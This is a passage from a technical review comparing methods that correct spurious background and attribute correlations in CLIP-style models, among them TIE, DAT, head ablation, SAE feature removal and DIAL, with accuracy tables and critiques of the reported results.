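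All of these steps are linear except rescaling the image embedding, which cannot change which prompt scores highest. Applying the linear steps to the class prompts in reverse order would therefore give the same predictions. Any advantage over Chuang and colleagues' method, which projects the prompts, must come from the choice of directions and from the amplification.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for the full method and for each half of it. ALIGN and AltCLIP are image–text models similar to CLIP.

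| Model | Data | Zero-shot | Removal only | Amplification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| ALIGN | Waterbirds | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| AltCLIP | Waterbirds | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | CelebA | 72.7% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 74.3% | 82.8% | 73.1% | 82.6% |
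| ALIGN | CelebA | 77.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| AltCLIP | CelebA | 79.7% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 77.2% |

RoboShot improved six of the eight cases. With the two CLIP models, removal produced most of the improvement, and amplification alone never changed the score by more than 2.5 points. The gains on Waterbirds are large partly because the initial scores are low. After RoboShot, ViT-L/14 scores 45.2%, almost the same as Chuang and colleagues' unrepaired ViT-L/14 scored with different prompts. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.7% to 79.9% with ViT-L/14 and from 90.1% to 78.5% with AltCLIP, although Adila and colleagues describe the loss of average accuracy over all their datasets as trivial.

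The method failed most clearly with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, about the level of random guessing. Adila and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that the harmful and helpful directions were indistinguishable in ALIGN's text space, so the edited image embeddings collapsed together. When the two steps were tested separately, removal alone caused nearly all of the drop, which fits this explanation. If a "harmful" direction contains much of the information about the bird, projecting it out leaves little to classify by. However, Adila and colleagues did not measure how much the directions overlapped.

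The directions also depend on the language model. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers, 39.9% with GPT-2's, 36.5% with LLaMA's and 32.4% with Flan-T5's. On CelebA, Flan-T5's answers lowered it from 72.7% to 68.2%. The wording of the concepts also affects accuracy. In a separate test that removed only "land" and "water", worst-group accuracy was 31.5%. Averaging the embeddings of many related terms for each concept raised it to 55.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.1% to 78.8%.

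### TIE: a different shift for each background

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) introduces TIE, which shifts image embeddings instead of projecting them. TIE subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every image with a given background.

They derive it from a simple model in which one coordinate of the embedding equals the background a (+1 or −1) plus noise, another equals the class y (+1 or −1) plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. For a fixed class direction w, a group with mean embedding μ and covariance matrix Σ has accuracy

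Φ(y w·μ / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the same normal probability function as in the analysis of SCER. Projection changes both μ and Σ, while translation changes only μ. Lu and colleagues look for the shift on each background that maximizes the sum of the group accuracies. On any one background, the scores of the two classes form two bell curves of equal width, and a shift moves both by the same amount. Total accuracy is highest when the decision threshold lies halfway between them, which gives

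v_a = −½(μ₁,ₐ + μ₋₁,ₐ) = (−a, 0, …, 0)

The best shift therefore cancels the average background component.

Accuracy depends on the shift only through its dot product with w, so any vector with the same dot product would do equally well. Lu and colleagues' proof therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the spurious direction is the best one. In a two-class problem, TIE gives each background its own decision threshold, which no fixed edit to the class prompts can do.

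In practice, v_a is the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo with a water background", scaled to length 1. The step size λ_a is the average of x·v_a over images with that background, and the update is

x ← x − λ_a v_a

In theory, the average should give both classes equal weight, which would require class labels. This matters if the images come from the Waterbirds training set, where most pictures with water show waterbirds. Lu and colleagues justify the simpler average with a test that found no significant difference between the two classes' mean projections (p = 0.78 and 0.40 for two CLIP models). The test doesn't prove the means are equal, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds peaked at a step size close to their estimate. The estimate still requires images from the task, which TIE's public code takes from the training split, according to *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations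 in Zero-Shot VLMs*.

### Translation and projection on the same embedding

Suppose typical water and land images have +1 and −1 in the first coordinate, typical waterbirds and landbirds have +1 and −1 in the second, and the class direction is w = (1, 1). A waterbird in a dense forest lies at (−2, 0.8). Its score is −1.2, so the classifier calls it a landbird. Projecting out the background direction (1, 0) removes the whole background component and moves the image to (0, 0.8), which scores 0.8 and is classified correctly. Translation adds only 1 to the first coordinate, which cancels a typical land background but leaves the rest of this unusually strong one. The image moves to (−1, 0.8), scores −0.2, and is still misclassified.

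Translation does better when the estimated direction is wrong. Suppose the direction estimated from text is (1, 0.5), which leans toward waterbirds. A waterbird on water at (1.5, 0.5) originally scores 2. Projection subtracts 1.4 times the estimated direction and leaves (0.1, −0.2), which scores −0.1, so a correct answer becomes an error. If both birds are equally common on water, translation subtracts (0.8, 0.4) and leaves (0.7, 0.1), which scores 0.8. Waterbirds lie further along the tilted direction than landbirds, so projection subtracts more from them and shrinks the difference between the two groups. Translation preserves that difference because it subtracts the same vector from both.

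With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the unrepaired classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 50%. The next table gives the results after each repair when the estimated direction is (1, α).

| α | Angle from the true direction | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 14° | 76.7% | 72.0% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 0.75 | 37° | 57.9% | 73.3% |

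Lu and colleagues also conclude that projection does better only when the direction is accurate. However, their formula for projection seems to contain an error, because for some class prompts it gives accuracies above 84%, the maximum possible from the bird coordinate alone. With the corrected formula and the class direction used here, projection remains better until α is about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 in their analysis. They also compared TIE with RoboShot on Waterbirds using 36 pairs of background phrases, and TIE depended less on the wording.

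### TIE and TIE* on Waterbirds and CelebA

TIE needs an attribute label for every image it classifies, because the label determines which shift to apply. This is unusual, since even group DRO's trained classifier needs only the image. A second version, TIE*, infers the attribute from whether the image is closer to the land prompt or the water prompt, then applies the matching shift.

Lu and colleagues report these results, with worst-group accuracy before average accuracy:

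| CLIP model | Data | Zero-shot | RoboShot | TIE* | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 41.4% / 68.5% | 54.4% / 71.9% | 61.2% / 76.9% | 71.4% / 79.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 31.9% / 83.7% | 45.2% / 64.4% | 61.6% / 79.0% | 78.8% / 84.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 35.4% / 80.6% | 26.6% / 69.1% | 34.1% / 81.2% | 53.0% / 83.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CelebA | 78.9% / 84.3% | 80.5% / 84.8% | 82.6% / 85.1% | 82.6% / 85.1% |
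| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 73.4% / 81.2% | 82.6% / 85.5% | 82.0% / 84.3% | 84.6% / 86.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 69.7% / 81.6% | 74.0% / 80.9% | 75.3% / 81.7% | 75.3% / 81.7% |

On Waterbirds, the attribute labels raise worst-group accuracy by 10 to 19 points. On CelebA, they add 2.6 points with ViT-L/14 and almost nothing with the other two models, probably because CLIP recognizes gender in a portrait more reliably than the background behind a bird. When TIE* misidentifies the background, it applies the shift meant for the other background.

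Lu and colleagues highlight that TIE beats the best earlier method on Waterbirds by 14.65 points with ViT-L/14. That method, Trager and colleagues' ideal words, scored 64.2% without attribute labels, while TIE*, the fairer comparison, scored 61.6%.

Lu and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, to recognize the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, using 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. They then used its predictions to choose how to shift ViT-B/32's image embeddings. Worst-group accuracy rose almost in proportion to the accuracy of the predicted backgrounds, and with 1,000 labels it was nearly as high as TIE's with true background labels.

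On Waterbirds, TIE and TIE* are weakest with ResNet-50. TIE* scored slightly below the unrepaired classifier, and calibrated projection of the prompts beat even TIE, with 64.8%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text direction for the background does not match the corresponding direction in the images. This is plausible, because the threshold changes by λ_a(v_a·w), which depends on the wording, as in text-based projection, and need not match the bias in the images.

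The choice of words matters for the same reason. With ViT-L/14, TIE* scored 54.0% on Waterbirds with the vague terms "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% with "water" and "land", and 65.3% with averages over specific terms such as "lake", "river" and "farmland".

With ALIGN on Waterbirds, where RoboShot had failed, TIE raised worst-group accuracy from 47.5% to 56.1% and TIE* raised it to 52.5%. This result would follow from the example above if ALIGN's background directions contain information about the birds. On skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches accompany benign lesions, TIE raised the worst-group accuracy of a medical version of CLIP from 42.2% to 65.9%, and TIE* raised it to 61.1%.

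### Density-aware translation

Despite its name, density-aware translation (DAT), a 2026 method, does not move the embeddings. It rescales the similarity between an image and each prompt according to how typical the image is of a group. For every combination of class and background, DAT collects a small reference set of images, chosen so that their average embedding stays close to the group's average. It then compares a test image z with its k nearest neighbours in each set:

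D(z) = (1/k) Σ_o dist_k(z) / dist_k(o)

Here o runs over those neighbours, and dist_k is the distance to an image's k-th nearest neighbour in the set. A value above 1 means that z lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, so it fits the group poorly. DAT computes the similarity s between the image and a prompt for the whole group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and divides it by D^λ. For each class, it also averages these corrected scores with the similarity to the ordinary class prompt. DAT then predicts the class with the highest corrected or averaged score.

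The theoretical argument for dividing by D^λ is that cosine similarity ignores the shape of each group's distribution of embeddings. If log D falls linearly as the log of the group's probability density rises, the division adds a term to the log score that favours groups in which such an image is more likely.

On Waterbirds, λ is 10, which makes the density term very strong. If D is 1.1, the term divides the similarity by 2.6, whereas CLIP's raw similarities to different prompts usually differ by much less. With this setting, DAT is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses labelled images, and the text has only a minor effect.

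| CLIP model | Data | TIE | DAT | TIE* | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds | 71.4% | 75.1% | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 78.8% | 83.3% | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 53.0% | 75.1% | 34.1% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | CelebA | 82.6% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 82.0% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 75.3% | 80.8% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

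These worst-group scores are higher than TIE's except on CelebA with ViT-B/32, where DAT also scores slightly below the unrepaired classifier. The gains are largest with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where text directions worked worst. This makes sense because DAT relies mainly on images.

DAT needs group labels for its reference sets, but it doesn't need to know the background of a test image. On Waterbirds, the reference sets contain 56 images per group, including every training image of a waterbird on land. Idrissi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same number of images per group and reached 89.1%. DAT* uses CLIP to infer the backgrounds of the reference images, but it still needs class labels to sort them by class. The paper calls both versions zero-shot because neither changes CLIP's weights, which is a much looser meaning of the term than a classifier made only from prompts.

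DAT* is also sensitive to the background prompts it uses to sort the reference images. Averaging several synonyms for each background raised its Waterbirds score with ViT-B/32 from 64.0% to 74.7%, while DAT's score hardly changed.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are weak evidence. On chest X-rays, it reports worst-group accuracies of 65.2% for DAT, 72.4% for DAT* and 52.2% for TIE. These percentages match 15 of 23, 21 of 29 and 12 of 23 images, so the advantage over TIE may come from a few X-rays. The paper also lists RoboShot at 69.6% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, which is probably a copying error for 26.6%, since the gap printed beside it fits only the lower figure.

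### FairerCLIP

*FairerCLIP* replaces fixed shifts and projections with learned nonlinear maps, one for image embeddings and one for prompt embeddings. With Z_I and Z_T as the new image and text representations, Y as the class and S as the spurious attribute, training maximizes

Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

Dep measures statistical dependence. For the terms with Y and S, it sums squared covariances between the representation and many functions of the label, so it can detect nonlinear relationships that a projection would miss. The last term keeps images aligned with their prompts. Training alternates between the two maps, holding one fixed while an eigenvalue calculation gives the best version of the other. This takes 32 seconds on Waterbirds.

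The same procedure runs with or without class labels. Without them, it starts from CLIP's own class predictions and updates them after every round. On CelebA, these updates raised worst-group accuracy to 86.1%, from 81.1% when the first predictions were kept. CLIP's attribute predictions stay fixed in both cases, because the representations contain less information about the attribute after each round. With ViT-L/14, adding class labels raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.1% to 86.0% but made no clear difference on CelebA.

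For a two-class task, each new representation is a single number, so the method amounts to training a small nonlinear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Like any trained classifier, it needs enough training images. With only 5% of the Waterbirds training set, its worst-group accuracy fell from 87.7% to 65.3%.

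## Ablating attention heads and sparse features inside CLIP's image encoder

The edits covered so far change the embeddings that CLIP's encoders output. An image embedding represents the bird and the background in one vector, and an estimated direction for one usually contains some of the other. Other methods work inside the image encoder, where some components may represent the background but not the bird. Most of this work uses CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT).

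### An image embedding as a sum of contributions

A ViT cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also adds a class token, whose final value becomes the output. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the tokens instead of replacing them. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to write the image embedding as a sum:

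x = Pz₀ + Σ_l Σ_h c_{l,h} + Σ_l m_l

Here z₀ is the starting value of the class token and P is CLIP's final projection. The vector c_{l,h} is what head h in layer l adds to the class token, after projection by P, and m_l is the same for the MLP in layer l. CLIP also normalizes the output before projecting it, but for any one image this normalization is a linear map plus a constant, so it can be folded into the terms.

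The score that separates two classes is a dot product with the class direction w, so it is also a sum, to which each head contributes c_{l,h}·w. Mean ablation replaces c_{l,h} with its average over a set of images, so the head no longer helps distinguish one image from another. Suppose a waterbird in a forest gets +0.3 from heads that respond to the bird and −0.5 from heads that respond to the place. The total is −0.2, so CLIP classifies it as a landbird. If the place heads contribute zero on average, ablating them raises the score to 0.3. Changing the class prompts could not do the same, because two images with identical embeddings can have different contributions from the ablated heads.

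Few of the terms have much direct effect on accuracy. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the MLP terms, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 points in three CLIP models. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference. These tests leave out indirect effects, because when an early layer changes the input to later layers, the result is counted in the later layers' terms.

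### Describing heads with text and removing the location heads

Head contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so text can describe them. An algorithm called TextSpan does this for one head at a time:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. Take 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT, and measure how much the contributions vary along the embedding of each.
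3. Keep the description with the most variation, then project its direction out of the contributions and the other descriptions.
4. Repeat, up to 60 times.

In ViT-L/14, the top descriptions for one head are an arch, a triangle and an oval, while those for another are photographs from Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads have no obvious theme, such as one whose list begins with a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet and a small object. The descriptions still capture most of what the heads do. When Gandelsman and colleagues projected each late head onto its 60 descriptions and ablated everything else, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

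To repair CLIP on Waterbirds, they read the lists, marked the heads that were associated with geography or type of place, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| CLIP model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.1% → 94.3% | 45.6% → 57.5% | 63.5% → 81.6% | 86.1% → 80.5% |
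| ViT-L/14 | 94.8% → 94.9% | 47.7% → 72.9% | 66.2% → 77.8% | 93.1% → 92.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.4% → 98.0% | 71.0% → 87.9% | 37.2% → 43.3% | 69.8% → 62.3% |

On ViT-L, ablation raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points with almost no loss on the common groups, a better result than projection usually gives. ViT-H, the largest model, gained only 6.1 points. It already favoured landbirds on both backgrounds, and removing background information does not correct a general preference for one class. Ablation also made it miss more of the waterbirds on water.

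As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy reached 52.3% with ViT-B, 57.7% with ViT-L and 37.0% with ViT-H. The best of five trials overstates the typical effect of ablating random heads, but the ten-point gain in ViT-L still suggests that part of the improvement doesn't come from removing location information. Some heads may be unhelpful for a given task. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, found that suppressing a single head in a Chinese version of CLIP raised average recall in image search from 79.9% to 81.1%.

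The repair needs no labelled images, but someone has to know that the background is the problem and read the descriptions of 64 heads.

### Features spread over several components

Many vision transformers have no text encoder, and some do not compute each component's contribution as a separate vector. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extend the method to such models. Their program works backwards from the output, splits every linear step into the terms it adds up, and stops at nonlinear steps. It then learns a linear map f_i from each component's contribution c_i to CLIP's embedding space by minimizing the average over images of

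1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), x_CLIP)

plus a penalty, λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀf_i − I‖. The cosine term makes the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's own embedding of the image. The penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that it cannot turn a minor feature of a component into its main one.

The resulting descriptions are rough. For a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared each component's ten descriptions with those from the model's own class vectors. Only 18.5% matched exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map.

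They also found that one component often encodes several features, such as colour or location, and that one feature often needs several components. They therefore score every component for every feature and choose what to ablate from the ranking. With CLIP on Waterbirds, this raised accuracy from 50.7% to 74.6% for waterbirds on land and from 53.4% to 74.4% for landbirds on water. The resulting worst-group accuracy of 74.4% is well above the 57.5% that manual selection reached with a model of the same size. However, accuracy on the common groups fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land.

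### Locate-Then-Correct

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, choose heads by comparing CLIP's errors with its correct answers. If CLIP misclassifies a waterbird on land, the background probably decided the matter, and if it gets the bird right, the bird probably did. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), works as follows:

1. Take the images whose background does not match the class, and separate those that CLIP gets wrong from those it gets right.
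2. For each image, find the head that contributes most to the predicted class's lead over the other class.
3. Compute how often each head comes top among the wrong answers and among the right ones.
4. Label a head spurious if it comes top clearly more often among the wrong answers, and a target head if it does so among the right ones.
5. Mean-ablate the spurious heads.
6. In the target heads, amplify directions for the true visual differences between the classes, as suggested by GPT-4o.

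Step 6 applies RoboShot's formula, c ← c + (u·c)u, to a few heads instead of the whole embedding. As printed, the algorithm does not make the directions perpendicular first, so the effects of similar directions compound. Five identical directions would multiply the component along u by 32.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for LTC and its parts.

| CLIP model | Zero-shot | Ablation only | Amplification only | Both | Both, random heads |
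|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 51.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% | 43.1% |

Amplification helped more than ablation in all three models, and adding ablation to amplification gained only 1.7 points in ViT-L. LTC is therefore better evidence that one can locate bird features in CLIP than that one can remove background features. The choice of heads clearly matters. Using random heads made the classifier worse, and amplifying the same directions in the whole embedding gave only 42.8% to 45.6%.

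Average accuracy rose too, from 72.3% to 84.1% with ViT-L. In the same experiments, Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection of the prompts nearly matched LTC's worst-group accuracy on ViT-L, with 73.3%, but reached only 18.1% on ViT-H. Ablating manually chosen heads gave 61.8% on ViT-L, far below the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reported. The two teams may have chosen different heads, and Yeo and colleagues point out that people can disagree about what a list of descriptions means.

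LTC needs more group labels than Yeo and colleagues suggest. They say they use group labels only for the validation set, but they list that set as having 4,795 images, 240 of them with mismatched backgrounds. Those figures match the standard Waterbirds training set, whereas the standard validation set has 1,199 images.

A second version uses CLIP's predictions of the background, but still needs class labels to identify wrong class predictions. It scored 75.5% on ViT-L and 73.7% on ViT-H, slightly better than with true labels, but only 61.8% on ViT-B. Fewer than 50 mismatched images were enough for some model sizes, but separating them from the rest can be essential. When Yeo and colleagues ran the comparison on all images, ViT-B's worst-group accuracy fell to 15% because the method amplified heads that encoded the background.

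LTC also works on top of a trained classifier. Yeo and colleagues trained a small network on CLIP's embeddings with a version of JTT that upweights images based on the groups CLIP predicts. Adding LTC raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 86.4% with ViT-B, from 81.6% to 89.6% with ViT-L and from 85.7% to 89.1% with ViT-H. These scores are close to those of group DRO with a ResNet-50.

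The benefit nearly disappeared on ordinary photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, with 1,000 classes to choose from. LTC raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points using the spurious heads it had found on Waterbirds. The other repairs in the comparison lowered accuracy.

### Zeroing SAE features layer by layer

A single head can carry both bird and background, so SAE features might allow finer edits. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and selected, in one layer at a time, the features

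F = { j : average zⱼ with the attribute > average zⱼ without it + τ }

They set these features to zero and run the remaining layers on the changed activations. Unlike the head ablations above, this edit can therefore affect what later heads compute.

Joseph and colleagues chose the threshold τ by searching between 0.000001 and 1 on validation images. Under a strict rule, they picked the τ that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized the worst group and let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. Setting τ therefore requires group labels on the validation images, as well as the attribute labels used to find the features. The CelebA task is reversed, with gender as the target and blond hair as the spurious attribute.

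| Task | Unrepaired worst group | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |
| CelebA, predicting gender | 77.78% | 81.11% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.67% (layer 9) |

These percentages correspond to gains of 14 of 642 waterbirds and 6 of 180 faces under the strict rule, and 91 and 16 under the relaxed rule. Each figure is the best of several SAEs in up to twelve layers, so some luck probably contributed. The main results table lists the 24.61% beside an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the appendix shows that the two come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 24.61% on the worst group had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, hardly above the original 68.81%.

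The controls suggest that the effect is real, at least on CelebA. Zeroing random SAE features never raised worst-group accuracy above 78.89% on CelebA or 22.59% on Waterbirds. Zeroing ordinary neurons chosen by the same rules reached 80.56% on CelebA and had no effect on Waterbirds. Even so, the best Waterbirds result is lower than the worst-group accuracy of any of Gandelsman and colleagues' models before repair.

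The selection rule may be part of the problem, because it does not hold the class fixed. Suppose a feature equals 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, whatever the background. Its average would be 0.84 higher on training images with water than on those with land, because waterbirds are much more common in the images with water. It would be among the first features selected, and zeroing it would remove the class information. The problem is milder in the reversed CelebA task, where 94% of blond people and 52% of the others are women, so the same kind of feature for women would have a difference of 0.43.

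The rule should also select only features for water and leave those for land, because Joseph and colleagues define the attribute on Waterbirds as a water background. But the worst group has 642 images, so it is one of the two waterbird groups, almost certainly waterbirds on land, where water features are already inactive.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLPs of a ViT at once. If x_l and y_l are the input and output of the MLP in layer l, then

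z_l = φ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} z_k

The function φ sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and training keeps ŷ_l close to y_l with few active features. Features in layer k can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. For a given image, Chen and colleagues measure the influence of feature s on feature t as a_s ∂a_t/∂a_s, where a_s and a_t are their activations. They sum this over the patches and keep only the most influential features and connections, which form a small graph they call a concept circuit.

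For the Waterbirds test, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32. They then extracted one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds, and mean-ablated every feature that appeared in only one of the two, since features for recognizing birds should appear in both. The method doesn't require anyone to interpret the features, but it needs background labels as well as class labels for the training images.

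| Repair | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE, a newer variant | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE, which edits the final embedding | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The transcoder did much better than either SAE, although all three used the same selection method, dictionary size and sparsity. Its features may describe CLIP's computation more accurately. In a separate test on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. The transcoder's circuits outperformed the SAE's by 24.4% on average.

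The study reports accuracy for landbirds and waterbirds on land, but not for either on water. This is a serious gap, because a general shift toward "waterbird" would also raise accuracy on waterbirds on land. Such a shift would most harm landbirds on water, where the background already favours the wrong answer. Ablation can cause general shifts. Removing random features pushed the classifier so far toward "landbird" that it classified every landbird on land correctly but misclassified 78% of waterbirds on land. Because two groups are missing, 71% is only an upper bound on worst-group accuracy after the transcoder repair.

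The selection method, like Joseph and colleagues' rule, does not hold the class fixed. Unless the images were balanced first, a feature for ducks might appear only in the water circuit and be removed along with the lake features.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mostly capture MLPs and reflect attention only indirectly. The MLPs have little direct effect on CLIP's embedding, so the ablations probably work by changing the inputs to later attention heads.

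Chen and colleagues also use the tool to search for cues that nobody has named. They look for features that connect strongly to a class but are rarely active when the class is present. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which both match cues found in earlier work. Two examples are not enough to tell how often the search misses a cue or wrongly flags one.

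### Why backgrounds are harder to remove than localized cues

Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as land and water are easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other features, and that localized features such as blond hair are easier to separate in later layers. Their best layers fit this idea, but the differences between layers are small, and each best layer was selected from many noisy results.

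A background covers most of the patches, so many heads can encode it. In ViT-L, descriptions of places appear among the heads of all four late layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise found that features are spread over components. If ten heads carried equal shares of the background cue, ablating the three most obvious ones would leave 70% of it.

On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues found that the heads to which LTC attributes errors are not the ones that best identify the background. Ablating the error-related heads leaves CLIP largely able to tell land from water, so Yeo and colleagues think these heads encode the association between background and bird. On pictures of people at work, the same heads identified gender and caused gender errors. Yeo and colleagues suggest the results differ because a background fills more of the image. Ablating the gender heads reduced the bias but did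 not remove it. For the ten most biased occupations, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 74.0 to 43.9 points with ViT-B, but only from 67.7 to 59.5 with ViT-H.

Among localized cues, ablation has worked most clearly against words written on a picture, which can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. Joseph and colleagues zeroed 495 of the 49,152 SAE features in the last layer. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points.

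However, Joseph and colleagues also selected features differently for the two tasks. For text, they compared each picture with a copy that had a word added, so nothing else differed between the two sets. On Waterbirds, they compared water images with land images that mostly showed a different kind of bird. That comparison may explain the weak Waterbirds result as much as the size of the background does, especially since Gandelsman and colleagues removed much of the same cue from ViT-L by choosing heads from text descriptions, without any labelled images. Because the birds in Waterbirds are cut-outs, one could run a cleaner test by pasting each bird onto both land and water and selecting the features that change.

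## Removing sparse concepts from CLIP's output embeddings

Researchers can also train an SAE on CLIP's final image embedding, so they don't have to access the encoder's internal activations or choose a layer. DIAL, the method in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, works this way. It needs CLIP's embeddings of a set of images, a pretrained SAE and the name of the spurious attribute. A version called DIAL+ doesn't need the name.

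### How DIAL chooses and removes features

DIAL uses a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once. With eight features per embedding dimension, the SAE for ViT-L/14 has 6,144 features. The method works as follows:

1. Let CLIP decide which images show an attribute such as a water background, using a prompt for the attribute and a prompt for its absence.
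2. Score each SAE feature j by (average zⱼ with the attribute − average zⱼ without it) × cos(Dⱼ, t), where Dⱼ is the feature's direction and t is the text embedding of the attribute.
3. Sort the features by the size of their scores, and keep them from the top until they hold a share α of the total.
4. Pool the features for all the attributes, here water and land. Drop those that point furthest from the pool's average direction, and compute perpendicular unit vectors that span the rest. These form the columns of a matrix Q.
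5. For images that look misplaced, replace the reconstructed embedding x̂ with x̂ − λQQᵀx̂, where λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a feature for waves averages 0.30 on water scenes and 0.05 on the others, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the text embedding. Its score is the difference between the averages times the cosine similarity, or 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If all the scores add up to 0.20 and α is 0.5, DIAL keeps this feature and stops, because its score is already half the total. Since the cutoff is a share of the total, DIAL can keep more features for a varied concept such as land than for a simple one such as a coloured patch.

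The cosine with the text adds almost nothing. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 68.69% with the full score, 68.85% with the activation gap alone and 50.29% with the cosine alone. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's text embeddings are a poor guide to how it represents backgrounds in images.

In step 4, DIAL also multiplies each feature by a weight before computing Q. Multiplying a vector by a nonzero number does not change the space it spans, so the weights have no effect and only the choice of which features to drop matters.

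DIAL corrects an image if it fails either of two tests for whether it looks misplaced. The first test compares the image with the average embedding of each class, using CLIP's predictions in place of class labels. For example, an image that CLIP classifies as a landbird fails if it is closer to the average embedding of the predicted waterbirds. The second test takes a vote over the predicted classes of the image's nearest neighbours, and the image fails if the result differs from its own predicted class.

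DIAL can also mix the embeddings of the class prompts into the class averages. On CelebA, the chosen setting replaces the averages with the prompt embeddings. The first test then repeats CLIP's original classification and can never differ from it, so DIAL selects images for correction using only the neighbours.

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DIAL reached a worst-group accuracy of about 69% when it corrected only the misplaced images, while projecting every image gave 51.56%. Selection helped much less on CelebA, adding 0.3 points with ViT-L/14 and 1.8 with ViT-B/32. Much of DIAL's advantage on Waterbirds therefore comes from correcting some images and not others, which no fixed edit to the class prompts could do.

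### How DIAL+ finds features without a name

DIAL+ replaces the first three steps with a search for SAE features that determine CLIP's predictions. For each image, it sets one feature at a time to zero and records those that change the predicted class. It then counts how often each feature was recorded among the images that look misplaced, and treats the most frequent ones as spurious.

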